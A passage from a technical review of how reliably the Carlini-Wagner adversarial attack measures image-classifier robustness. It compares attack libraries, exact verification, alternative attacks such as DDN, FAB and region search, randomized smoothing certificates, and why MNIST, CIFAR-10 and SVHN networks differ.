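| CIFAR-10, Lyapunov defence | 30.2–33.5% | 74.0–78.7% |

Accuracy rises from 31.8% to 87.2% for the MNIST network with weight decay, and from 15.7% to 40.7% for its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The second attack almost certainly did nothing, because with c = 0 the objective contains only the distance from the original image, which is already zero, so Adam cannot reduce it.

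Other results in the paper also suggest that the right-hand column shows clean accuracy. Rahnama and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 44% for a CIFAR-10 network with all spectral norms below 1, compared with 44.1% in that column. The MNIST network with weight decay scores 87.0% under a very small one-step attack, compared with 87.2% in the column.

The attack's settings change how the defences compare. On CIFAR-10, limiting every spectral norm to 1 seems slightly better than ordinary training under the first settings but 28 points worse under the second. It seems worse there only because it lowers clean accuracy.

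The first attack did move the images, but it also fell well short, leaving accuracy between 15.7% and 47.0% with no limit on distance. On MNIST, it used 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, settings at which black pixels hardly change. On CIFAR-10, the likelier problem is the constant c. Rahnama and colleagues say they followed the CleverHans tutorials, but they don't give the number of search steps. If c stayed at 0.01, it would be too small for an image with a margin of 5 and an adversarial example at distance 0.3, which requires a c of about 0.036.

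They conclude that their method improves robustness against C&W. The defended networks score higher in most cases, but on MNIST one of the three scores below the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, their advantage of 4 to 7 points is about as large as the difference in clean accuracy. Neither group of settings makes the attack strong enough to show whether the method improves robustness.

### Accuracy against the number of iterations

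A more informative test keeps the attack running and records how accuracy changes. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) did this on MNIST with CleverHans in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*. In a binarized network, the weights and outputs of the hidden layers can only be +1 or −1, which saves memory and computation. One variant also draws one layer's weights at random each time it classifies an image.

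They used targeted attacks, trying all nine wrong classes for each test image.

| MNIST network | 100 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0–1.8% | 0% |
| Binarized | 22% | 19% |
| Binarized, adversarially trained | 29% | 19% |
| Binarized with random weights | 71% | 38% |

The first two binarized rows are for the largest networks, and the last is for the smallest one with random weights. Adversarial training seems to add seven points of accuracy at 100 iterations, but the benefit disappears at 1,000. The network with random weights loses almost half its accuracy, yet the paper's conclusion still compares its 71% with 1.8% for the best full-precision network.

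Stopping at 100 iterations is tempting because running the attack for 1,000 took about a hundred times as long as training the networks without PGD.

The ordinary binarized network's result is harder to interpret because its accuracy changes by only three points. A flat curve shows that more of the same search won't help much, but adversarial examples may remain. Rounding weights and outputs to ±1 has no useful gradient, so training and attacks both use an approximate one. Galloway and colleagues found that FGSM at an L∞ limit of 0.3 left the largest binarized network with 78% accuracy when the attack used the network's own gradients. Examples made on a small substitute network at the same limit reduced its accuracy to 39%, so the attack using the network's own gradients had missed many adversarial examples.

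When the weights are random, each Adam step uses the gradient of a slightly different network, so successive steps partly cancel. The attack may also record a success on one draw of the weights, after which another draw classifies the same image correctly. Averaging the gradient over many draws would address the cancellation, and a positive confidence κ would help a success hold across draws, while more iterations help only indirectly.

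### Five libraries, five accuracies

The same nominal budget can give different results in different libraries, because they implement the attack differently. The best evidence is *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which tested 102 attack implementations under a common limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. This limit counts both forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute gradients, so it allows roughly 1,000 ordinary iterations. For C&W, the search over c had to fit within the same limit.

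The benchmark tested five libraries' versions of the C&W attack on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set. The table converts their success rates into accuracy with no distance limit. The clean accuracies come from one of the benchmark's attacks, which was faulty and classified each image once without changing it.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Foolbox | AdvLib | CleverHans | TorchAttacks | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
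|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 89.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 92.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 27.1% | 38.8% |
| Certified defence | 39.0% | 0.4% | 11.9% | 23.7% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 65.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 63.1% |

On the undefended network, the choice of library hardly affects this measure. On the network with adversarial training and data augmentation, it changes the accuracy from 0% to 38.8%. On the network that obfuscates its gradients, the toolbox's version fooled the classifier on only about 4% of the test images it had originally classified correctly, while Foolbox's fooled it on almost all of them.

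Testing an implementation on an undefended network is therefore not enough. All five versions would pass, but three would seriously overstate the accuracy of at least one defended network.

Part of the toolbox's problem is extra computation, which Cinà and colleagues trace to calculating gradients separately for the two logits in the margin. This takes two backward passes instead of one. On the network with data augmentation, the attack made only 476 forward passes before reaching the limit. It might do better with a higher limit, so these results may not show its best performance.

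On the same network, the TorchAttacks version stopped after 553 forward and 553 backward passes, with almost half of its compute budget unused, so a lack of compute doesn't explain its results. It uses a single value of c instead of searching for one, which would explain why it always succeeded on a network with large logit gradients but failed many times on one with small gradients.

Accuracy with no distance limit also does not show how close the successful adversarial examples are to the original images. The benchmark's optimality score compares an attack's accuracy-versus-distance curve with the best curve obtainable from all the tested attacks, and 100% means that the two match. On the undefended network, both TorchAttacks and AdvLib succeeded on every image. AdvLib scored 96.0%, but TorchAttacks scored only 65.3% because it found examples much farther away than necessary.

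The two measures can rank implementations in opposite orders. On the network with obfuscated gradients, TorchAttacks left 48.6% accuracy and Foolbox left 0.7%, but TorchAttacks had the slightly higher optimality score, 69.3% against 67.3%. TorchAttacks failed on far more images but apparently found closer adversarial examples on many of the others.

The benchmark may overrate some libraries because it saves the closest adversarial example found during each run, while many libraries return only the last image, which may be worse. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) say that libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. They recommend auditing an implementation before using it to evaluate a model.

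### What a paper needs to report

A C&W accuracy is interpretable only if readers can tell how hard the attack searched and what counted as a success. At a minimum, a paper should give:

- the library and its version, with any changes to the code;
- the norm, whether the attack was targeted, and the confidence κ;
- the starting c and the number of search steps, or a clear statement that c was fixed;
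- the learning rate, the iterations per search step, the early-stopping rule and any random starts;
- the pixel scale and the distance limit, if there was one;
- the number of test images, the treatment of images misclassified before the attack, and the treatment of failed searches.

"Default settings" can stand in for some of these only if the paper names the version, since the defaults differ so much.

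The reported settings don't show whether the attack was run for long enough. The most direct check is to rerun it on a few hundred images with ten times as many iterations. If accuracy falls, as it did from 71% to 38% for the binarized network with random weights, the first run used too few iterations, and the second may have too. There can also be too few search steps. If the attack succeeds on many images only at the largest c the search can reach, other images probably needed a larger one.

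Measuring the change in each final image, including those from failed searches, would have immediately revealed a starting c of 0, because every change would have been zero. On MNIST, checking whether any black pixels became visibly grey is also useful.

A linear model makes it easy to test the attack's implementation. The formula for the distance to the boundary, corrected for pixel limits, gives the right answer for each image, and a working attack should come very close to it. Dividing all the weights and biases by 100 and repeating the attack then tests the search over c, because the distances should stay the same.

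## How close does the attack come to the smallest possible change?

On ordinary networks, the C&W attack usually comes within about 20% of the smallest distance anyone has found or proved. It does far worse on some defended MNIST networks. On one of them, accuracy under the attack was 64% at an L2 distance of 2, when the true figure was at most 3%.

### Bounds from above and below

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A lower bound requires a proof that no image within some distance is adversarial, and a failed search doesn't prove this. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.8 and a proof rules out any within 0.5, the nearest one lies between 0.5 and 0.8 away.

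Attacks and proofs also bound accuracy at distance ε. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 images. It mislabels 30 of them, either unmodified or after an attack within ε, and a proof shows that it labels another 55 correctly under every change within ε. The other 15 are unresolved, so the true accuracy at ε is between 55% and 70%. A better attack could lower the upper bound by breaking some of those 15, and a better proof could raise the lower bound.

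Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) calculated such bounds with an exact solver in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The table shows some of their error rates, converted to accuracies. All four networks were trained using certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss an attacker could cause. The perturbation limits are in the L∞ norm.

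| Network | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Solver's upper bound | Solver's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

The bounds meet in the first two rows, so the accuracy there is known exactly. The accuracy measured with PGD was almost right at ε = 0.1 but nearly ten points too high at ε = 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the closest one was only just within the limit.

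### How an exact solver works

Most of the networks discussed here use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which units were on, the network would be linear, and finding the closest adversarial example would be a routine convex problem. The problem is difficult because changing the image switches units on and off.

A mixed-integer program represents each switch by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input s is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output r satisfies

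$$r\ge 0,\quad r\ge s,\quad r\le u\,a,\quad r\le s-l(1-a).$$

r is 0 when a = 0 and equals s when a = 1. The solver searches over the settings of all the switches and discards a group of settings once it proves that the group contains no adversarial example closer than the best found so far. Given enough time, it returns either the closest adversarial example or a proof that none exists within the limit.

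L∞ and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) can be minimized with a linear program. L2 makes the objective quadratic, which requires a different type of solver. The exact tests of C&W below use L∞ or L1 versions of the attack, so they are only indirect evidence about the L2 attack.

### The gap on small networks

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested the attack on a fully connected MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They targeted each of the nine wrong classes for ten images, giving 90 cases. For each case, they started from the C&W example and used Reluplex, another exact solver, to find the smallest adversarial distance to within 0.001.

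| Network and distance | Cases solved | Mean C&W distance | Mean smallest distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The solver finished only six cases for the ordinary network with L1, too few to be useful. Including the unfinished cases would make C&W look better (6.0% instead of 11.6% in the first row), but only because the solver ran out of time before improving on its examples.

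Some gaps are much larger than the averages. In many cases the closest adversarial example was 30 or 40% nearer to the original image than the one C&W found, and if the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for the others. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient descent starting in the wrong direction. A small step towards the true closest example corrected this, but random steps made little difference. This suggests that random restarts near the original image, which the 2016 version of C&W included, won't reliably close the gap.

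*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) reports a much larger test with Tjeng and colleagues' solver, on about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine small networks per dataset, some adversarially trained. The table shows how far, on average, the L∞ distances exceeded the exact minimum.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| C&W, thorough settings | 17.5% | 10.7% |
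| C&W, faster settings | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| PGD, with a search over ε | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Closest result from seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

PGD came closest to the smallest possible change on MNIST, and DeepFool came closest on CIFAR-10. Taking the best result from all seven attacks for each image removed most of the error. When computing time is fixed, running a few different attacks may therefore be more useful than running one attack for longer.

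Marro and Lombardi also point out that a consistent error is easy to correct. If an attack always overshot by 10%, one could scale its distances down. A straight line fitted to the pooled distances predicted the exact ones almost perfectly (R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10), but the fit was weaker for C&W alone (0.910 and 0.926). The correction would need recalibrating for a different kind of classifier.

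These networks were much smaller than the ones people normally evaluate, with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were only 48 to 56% accurate. Even so, the experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, and the solver couldn't establish the exact minimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

### Why exact verification doesn't reach ResNets

The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. In practice, the running time depends on how many ReLUs could switch between on and off within the distance limit. If the solver can show that a unit stays on or stays off for every allowed image, it doesn't have to consider both cases for that unit.

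Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture, each with 4,804 ReLUs. In the network with certified training, about 121 ReLUs per image could switch between active and inactive, and verification took an average of 3.5 seconds. The adversarially trained network had 546 such ReLUs per image, and verifying it took an average of 136 seconds.

The residual network in the earlier table had 107,496 units, but certified training had left fewer than 2% of them able to switch. The network's clean accuracy was also only 27%, so its result doesn't show that exact verification can handle ordinarily trained ResNets. A ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10 has about 557,000 ReLUs, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them stable. Computing exact distances for such a network is infeasible, so researchers compare attacks with one another instead.

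### Faster searches for the same minimum

The search over c accounts for much of C&W's computation. Rony found that the best value on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, a factor of about 65,000. Rony's decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) removes c by treating distance and misclassification separately. At each step, DDN moves the image in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss, then projects it onto a sphere around the original. The sphere's radius shrinks by 5% if the image is already misclassified and grows by 5% otherwise. The radius soon settles around the decision boundary, while the gradient steps continue the search for a direction in which the boundary is closer. DDN scales every gradient to the same length, so very small cross-entropy gradients affect it much less than they affect other attacks, unless they have rounded to zero.

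The next table compares untargeted L2 attacks on the first 1,000 test images. Both networks use Carlini and Wagner's architectures and ordinary training. In the median, a failed attack counts as the distance to a uniform grey image.

| Dataset and attack | Success | Median L2 distance | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, C&W, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.412 | 54,007 |
| MNIST, C&W, 1 × 100 | 99.4% | 1.641 | 100 |
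| MNIST, DeepFool | 75.4% | 2.291 | 98 |
| MNIST, DDN | 100% | 1.451 | 100 |
| MNIST, DDN | 100% | 1.434 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.145 | 36,009 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W, 1 × 100 | 99.8% | 0.162 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.150 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 100% | 0.133 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 100% | 0.132 | 1,000 |

On MNIST, the full C&W attack still found the closest examples, though DDN came within 3% of its median with about 1/500 of the gradient evaluations. On CIFAR-10, DDN did better with only 100 evaluations. The median of the true smallest distances can't be higher than DDN's median of 0.132, so C&W's median was at least 10% too high. DDN also rounded its images to whole pixel levels, which should, if anything, put it at a slight disadvantage.

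The order reversed on a Wide ResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10, where the median perturbation was 0.127 for C&W and 0.137 for DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation that C&W, DDN or DeepFool found for each image gave a median of 0.122, about 4% below C&W alone. This is some of the more direct evidence that C&W's L2 attack works well on undefended residual networks, but all three attacks could have missed smaller perturbations.

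Two other methods also avoid the search over c. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* introduced FAB, which, like DeepFool, approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface. To stay near the original image, FAB projects both the current image and the original onto that surface, then moves to a point between the two projections. Whenever it crosses the boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues searching for a closer adversarial image. It has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits doesn't change its results. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

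*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALMA, an attack that keeps a weight on misclassification but adjusts it during the search. ALMA raises the weight while the image is correctly classified and lowers it once the image is misclassified, so one run replaces C&W's nine. On one MNIST image, the weight fluctuated and the attack ended at an L2 distance of 2.13; averaging the weight over recent steps reduced the distance to 1.71. ALMA also works with distances other than L2, including measures of perceived colour difference. Rony and colleagues report results competitive with attacks designed for each distance, with similar or less computation.

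### Where C&W misses by a wide margin

DDN and C&W both follow gradients from the original image, so they can miss the same closer adversarial examples. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) instead uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Its attack finds the closest adversarial example in one region by solving a convex problem, then samples a nearby point and tries the region that contains it. It starts from training images of other classes and first moves each one towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, so the gradient at the original image doesn't affect where the search begins.

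The table gives accuracy at an L2 distance of ε on the first 500 test images. C&W used 40 search steps over c with 100,000 iterations per step, and PGD used 10,000 random restarts.

| Network | ε | C&W | PGD | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.5 | 8.8% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| MNIST, L2 adversarial training | 2.5 | 46.4% | 36.6% | 41.6% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 2.0 | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
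| MNIST, L∞ certified training | 2.0 | 66.2% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.2 | 43.2% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 adversarial training | 1.0 | 20.4% | 32.2% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 1.0 | 22.8% | 33.2% | 22.8% |

On these three CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under C&W was never more than 1.8 points above the lowest accuracy achieved by any attack, at any distance tested. Croce and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples for these networks are so close to the original images that even weak attacks can find good ones.

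On MNIST, C&W was reliable only for the undefended network. The third row is the most worrying, because neither a very large C&W run nor 10,000 restarts of PGD came close to the smallest possible change. The network in that row resists changes within the L∞ limit used in its training. It was only slightly harder to fool in L2 than the undefended network, even though its protection had appeared to carry over to L2.

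The usual check, running the attack for more iterations, would not have revealed this. Raising the number of C&W iterations from 10,000 to 100,000 lowered the accuracy only from 65.2% to 64.4%. The search had converged, as the small drop suggests, but on adversarial examples that were not the closest to the original images.

Rony evaluated an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group, probably the same one. The best of C&W, DeepFool and DDN left it with 67.3% accuracy at distance 1.5, while region search reduced accuracy to 25.8% at that distance. The samples differ, but that can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 40 points. Taking the best result from several attacks can still miss adversarial examples if none of the attacks searches where those examples are.

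Region search works only on networks built from piecewise linear parts, and it is slow. Attacking 500 images on the undefended CIFAR-10 network took 150 hours on one GPU, compared with 55 hours for C&W and less than a minute for DeepFool. Region search also found fewer adversarial examples than PGD on the MNIST network with L2 adversarial training.

There is less evidence for large defended ResNets. Croce and colleagues tested an adversarially trained residual network with 2.9 million units on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They left out C&W because its default settings gave no meaningful results. PGD and region search agreed to within three points at every distance. C&W did better in Rony's results for a similar network, where its median change of 0.605 was about 4% above that of the best of the three attacks. None of these comparisons includes SVHN.

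### Certificates for larger networks

Randomized smoothing can prove L2 robustness for a ResNet, at the price of changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the correct label has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

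can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.32, and with p = 0.99 it is 0.58.

The method uses only the network's labels, so depth and the number of ReLUs don't matter. But p, the probability that a noisy copy of the image is labelled correctly, has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 100,000 noisy copies are labelled correctly, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. The certified distance is then about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25, which is the most that can be certified for any image without more samples or more noise. More noise also makes images harder to recognise. Methods of this kind have typically certified about 40% to 70% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 distance of 0.5, and the higher figures tend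 to rely on extra training data or a large denoising network.

That guarantee is substantial compared with the median distance of about 0.13 at which C&W and DDN fool undefended CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST the corresponding distance is about 1.4, so a certificate has to be larger to be equally impressive. Certifying that distance with p = 0.99 requires noise with σ = 0.6. This is strong noise for pixels between 0 and 1, but handwritten digits remain fairly legible under it.

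A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, whose decision boundaries differ from the original network's, so it can't serve as the lower bound for a C&W result on the original. To get both an upper and a lower bound from smoothing, one has to attack the smoothed classifier, averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of the input at each step.

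## Why do MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers differ?

In every comparison below, fooling an undefended MNIST network takes a larger L2 change than fooling a CIFAR-10 one. The ratio ranges from about 2 to 12, so it depends on the networks as well as the images. SVHN is probably closer to CIFAR-10 than to MNIST, but the published distances conflict.

### The original distances

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two networks of the same general design. Each has four convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, two pooling steps and two fully connected hidden layers. The MNIST network has 32 filters in each of its first two convolutional layers, 64 in each of the next two, and 200 units in each hidden layer. The corresponding numbers for the CIFAR-10 network are 64, 128 and 256, respectively. Clean accuracy was 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

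The table gives mean distances. "Best case" is the easiest of the nine wrong classes to target, "average case" is a random one, and "worst case" is the hardest. The last two rows come from companion attacks, one of which minimises the largest change to any value and the other the number of changed pixels. Every attack succeeded on every image.

| Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
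| L2, best case | 1.36 | 0.17 | 8.0 |
| L2, average case | 1.76 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| L2, worst case | 2.60 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| L∞, best case | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 14 |
| Pixels changed, best case | 8.5 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The best-case L2 ratio of 8 is partly due to clean accuracy. An image that the network already mislabels needs no change, so its distance counts as zero, and about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images are mislabelled. The mean over the rest is 0.17/0.8, or about 0.21, which lowers the ratio to 6.4. The average case has few such zeros, because a mislabelled image seldom already has the randomly chosen label. The average-case ratio is even lower.

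Dividing the L2 distance by the square root of the number of values in an image gives a root-mean-square change per value of 1.36/28 = 0.049 on MNIST and 0.17/55.4 = 0.0031 on CIFAR-10. This raises the ratio between the two datasets from 8 to about 16. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the change is about 12 levels for MNIST and less than one for CIFAR-10. Also excluding the mislabelled images gives a ratio of about 13.

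None of these is the correct ratio. The raw L2 distances determine accuracy at a given L2 limit, while the per-value figures better indicate how faint the change is. The choice of norm matters even more, since the gap is 14 times in L∞ but only 1.4 times in the number of changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that "results between models are not directly comparable". In their example, changing an ImageNet label requires altering about ten times as many pixels as changing an MNIST label, but an ImageNet image has 114 times as many pixels.

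The CIFAR-10 network also overfitted badly, with 98% accuracy on training images and 80% on validation images. Later results suggest that a better network would not close the gap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 91.5% accuracy and an MNIST network with 99.4%. The mean distances for targeted attacks were 0.169 on CIFAR-10 and 2.05 on MNIST, a ratio of 12. They may not have chosen the targets in the same way as before, so these distances are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

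Search errors can't explain much of the gap either. On ordinary networks, the attack usually comes within about 20% of the smallest known distance, while Rony's untargeted medians, 1.41 and 0.145, differ by a factor of nearly 10.

### Where SVHN falls

Three studies give C&W distances for SVHN, and they disagree about whether it is easier or harder to attack than CIFAR-10.

The best documented comparison is in *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*, whose undefended networks had mean L2 distances of 0.96 on MNIST, 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on SVHN. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks have six and follow VGG, a convolutional design without shortcuts. Clean accuracy was 99.1% on MNIST, 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on SVHN. The attack used ten search steps over c, starting at 0.5, with 500 iterations per step and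 a learning rate of 0.1. The researchers chose these settings so that more iterations would not reduce the distances.

The MNIST distance here is only 2.3 times the CIFAR-10 distance, a much smaller gap than in the original paper. The SVHN result also requires some caution because the SVHN network has half as many filters per layer as the CIFAR-10 network. The sample may be unusual too, since it includes only images that the undefended network and several modified versions all classified correctly.

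*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) instead puts SVHN between the other two, with mean distances of 1.55 on MNIST, 1.16 on SVHN and 0.35 on CIFAR-10. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) reports 2.37 on SVHN and 2.70 on CIFAR-10. Both studies also used a version of BIM that stops as soon as the label changes, which provides a useful check on these results.

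| Study | SVHN, C&W | SVHN, BIM | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-10, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Feinman and colleagues | 2.37 | 0.83 | 2.70 | 0.48 |

C&W minimises L2 distance and BIM doesn't, so C&W's mean distance should be smaller. In Feinman and colleagues' results, it is about three times as large as BIM's on SVHN and more than five times as large on CIFAR-10. Their C&W attack left less than 1% accuracy on both datasets, so it found adversarial examples, but they were much farther from the original images than necessary. A large confidence κ would have this effect. In the other study, C&W did better than BIM on CIFAR-10 but worse on SVHN, so the C&W distance of 1.16 on SVHN is probably too high.

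In both studies, BIM distances are about twice as large on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, but this may be an artefact of step size. FGSM's mean distances in the same studies (7.08 on SVHN and 2.74 on CIFAR-10) imply changes of about 0.13 and 0.05 per input value, respectively. If BIM also took larger steps on SVHN, it would have overshot the decision boundary by more.

It is therefore unclear whether SVHN or CIFAR-10 classifiers are harder to attack. At the same L∞ limit, BIM left Goibert and Dohmatob's LeNets with 11.7% accuracy on SVHN and 1.5% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that SVHN is slightly harder to attack. The best C&W measurements suggest the opposite.

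### Distance between the classes

In the available L2 measurements, digits of different classes are closer together than photographs of different classes, so greater distance between classes does not seem to explain the MNIST results. According to Fawzi and colleagues' figures, on the usual pixel scale, a handwritten 4 or 5 is about 6.5 from the nearest image of the other class, while a CIFAR-10 airplane or automobile is about 12 away.

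The best-case C&W change is about 20% of the distance to another class on MNIST and about 2% on CIFAR-10. These proportions are rough, since they combine distances for two pairs of classes with attacks on ten-class networks. But they show that the CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a boundary to lie much farther from the images, so crowding among the photographs doesn't explain why the classifiers are fragile.

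L2 distance between photographs is a poor measure of how different the objects are. Two pictures of the same airplane can be far apart because one has a brighter sky. A large distance between classes helps a classifier only if its decision depends on the differences that separate the classes.

Fawzi and colleagues' two-class linear models needed a smaller average change for an image to be misclassified on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, the reverse of the order for convolutional networks. The two-class tasks are easier than ten-class classification, and the CIFAR-10 model was much less accurate, but the reversal is still hard to explain by differences between the images alone.

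### The number of pixels

CIFAR-10 images have almost four times as many values as MNIST images. More values make an L∞ attack stronger, because the attacker can change each value by ε and the effects on the logits add up. An L2 attack doesn't gain strength in this way, because spreading the change over more values leaves less for each one.

Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet result is evidence against a simple effect of dimension on L2 distance. Their untargeted attack on Inception v3, a large convolutional network, needed a mean L2 change of 0.32. This is about 1.5 times the 0.21 for correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, although the ImageNet inputs have 87 times as many values. The networks are very different, so dimension may still have an effect, but it clearly doesn't determine the distance by itself. It also can't explain a difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10, which have the same image format.

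Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, varied the input dimension by resizing the images of all three datasets and training networks on each size. They measured the share of correctly classified images that the networks still classified correctly after each attack, including the L2 version of C&W. This share was generally lower for larger images. Under attacks other than C&W, it was also low for the smallest images, which Sun and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

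Resizing images is a good way to test the effect of pixel count, because it keeps the content nearly the same. Survival under C&W is a less suitable measure, because it only counts failed searches. Enlarging an image gives the optimiser more pixels to change in the same number of steps, which could make the search more successful without making adversarial examples any closer to the original image. Measuring distances would have distinguished closer adversarial examples from a more successful search.

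Sun and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of the classes, and adversarial accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. That makes sense, since each added class is another possible wrong answer. But the number of classes can't explain the differences between the three full datasets, because they all have ten.

### How much training data robustness needs

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have similar numbers of training images, which may be enough to learn robust decision boundaries for digits but not for photographs.

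Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), start with a simplified problem. Two classes have average images θ and −θ, and every image is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise in each of d pixels. They set the noise level so that a single training image is enough for 99% clean accuracy. To withstand L∞ changes of a constant size ε, the number of training images n has to be at least of the order

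$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

and a number of order ε²√d is sufficient. The lower bound applies to every learning method, so a better algorithm can't avoid it.

A linear classifier that uses one training image as its template illustrates the reason. Most of that template is noise. This does little harm on a new image, because the new image's noise is unrelated to the template's and the errors largely cancel. But an attacker can change every pixel to oppose the template, so the noisy parts all add to the error. Averaging more training images into the template reduces the noise and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

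The bound gives a reason why robustness needs more data than clean accuracy. But going from 784 to 3,072 pixels only roughly doubles √d, so dimension alone would account for only a modest part of the difference between datasets.

Schmidt and colleagues then tested real images. They trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a wider ResNet on SVHN, using adversarial training on subsets of different sizes. The attack was PGD with an L∞ limit. For each subset, they kept the best result over several network sizes and several L∞ limits used in training.

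On all three datasets, classifiers needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on clean images. This is clearest on SVHN because it has enough training images for clean accuracy to level off. Adversarial accuracy kept improving well after that point, so the network was still learning from the additional images in ways that clean accuracy didn't measure.

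The gap between training and test accuracy under attack was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. A wide residual network learned to classify practically all attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images, although its clean test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, accuracy on attacked test images was around 90%, close to the training figure. On CIFAR-10, the network therefore fits attacked training images but fails to generalise to attacked test images.

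These results concern adversarially trained networks, whereas the C&W distances above come from ordinarily trained ones. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for robustness, so more data won't necessarily improve it. Sun and colleagues found that as they added training images, clean accuracy rose but robustness to attack at first fell. It recovered only when they added more images, some of them from an image generator. Robustness began to recover with the least data on MNIST, more on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in MNIST's format), and the most on CIFAR-10, which fits the idea that harder datasets need more data.

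The second half of that curve is doubtful. Sun and colleagues report that survival approached 100% with enough data, and they regard this as real robustness. Under C&W, a rate near 100% would mean that nearly every search for an adversarial example failed. Their networks' gradients also shrank towards zero as the networks became more confident. They argue that this isn't gradient obfuscation because they added no special defence, but vanishing gradients can stop an attack whatever their cause.

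### Nearly black and nearly white pixels

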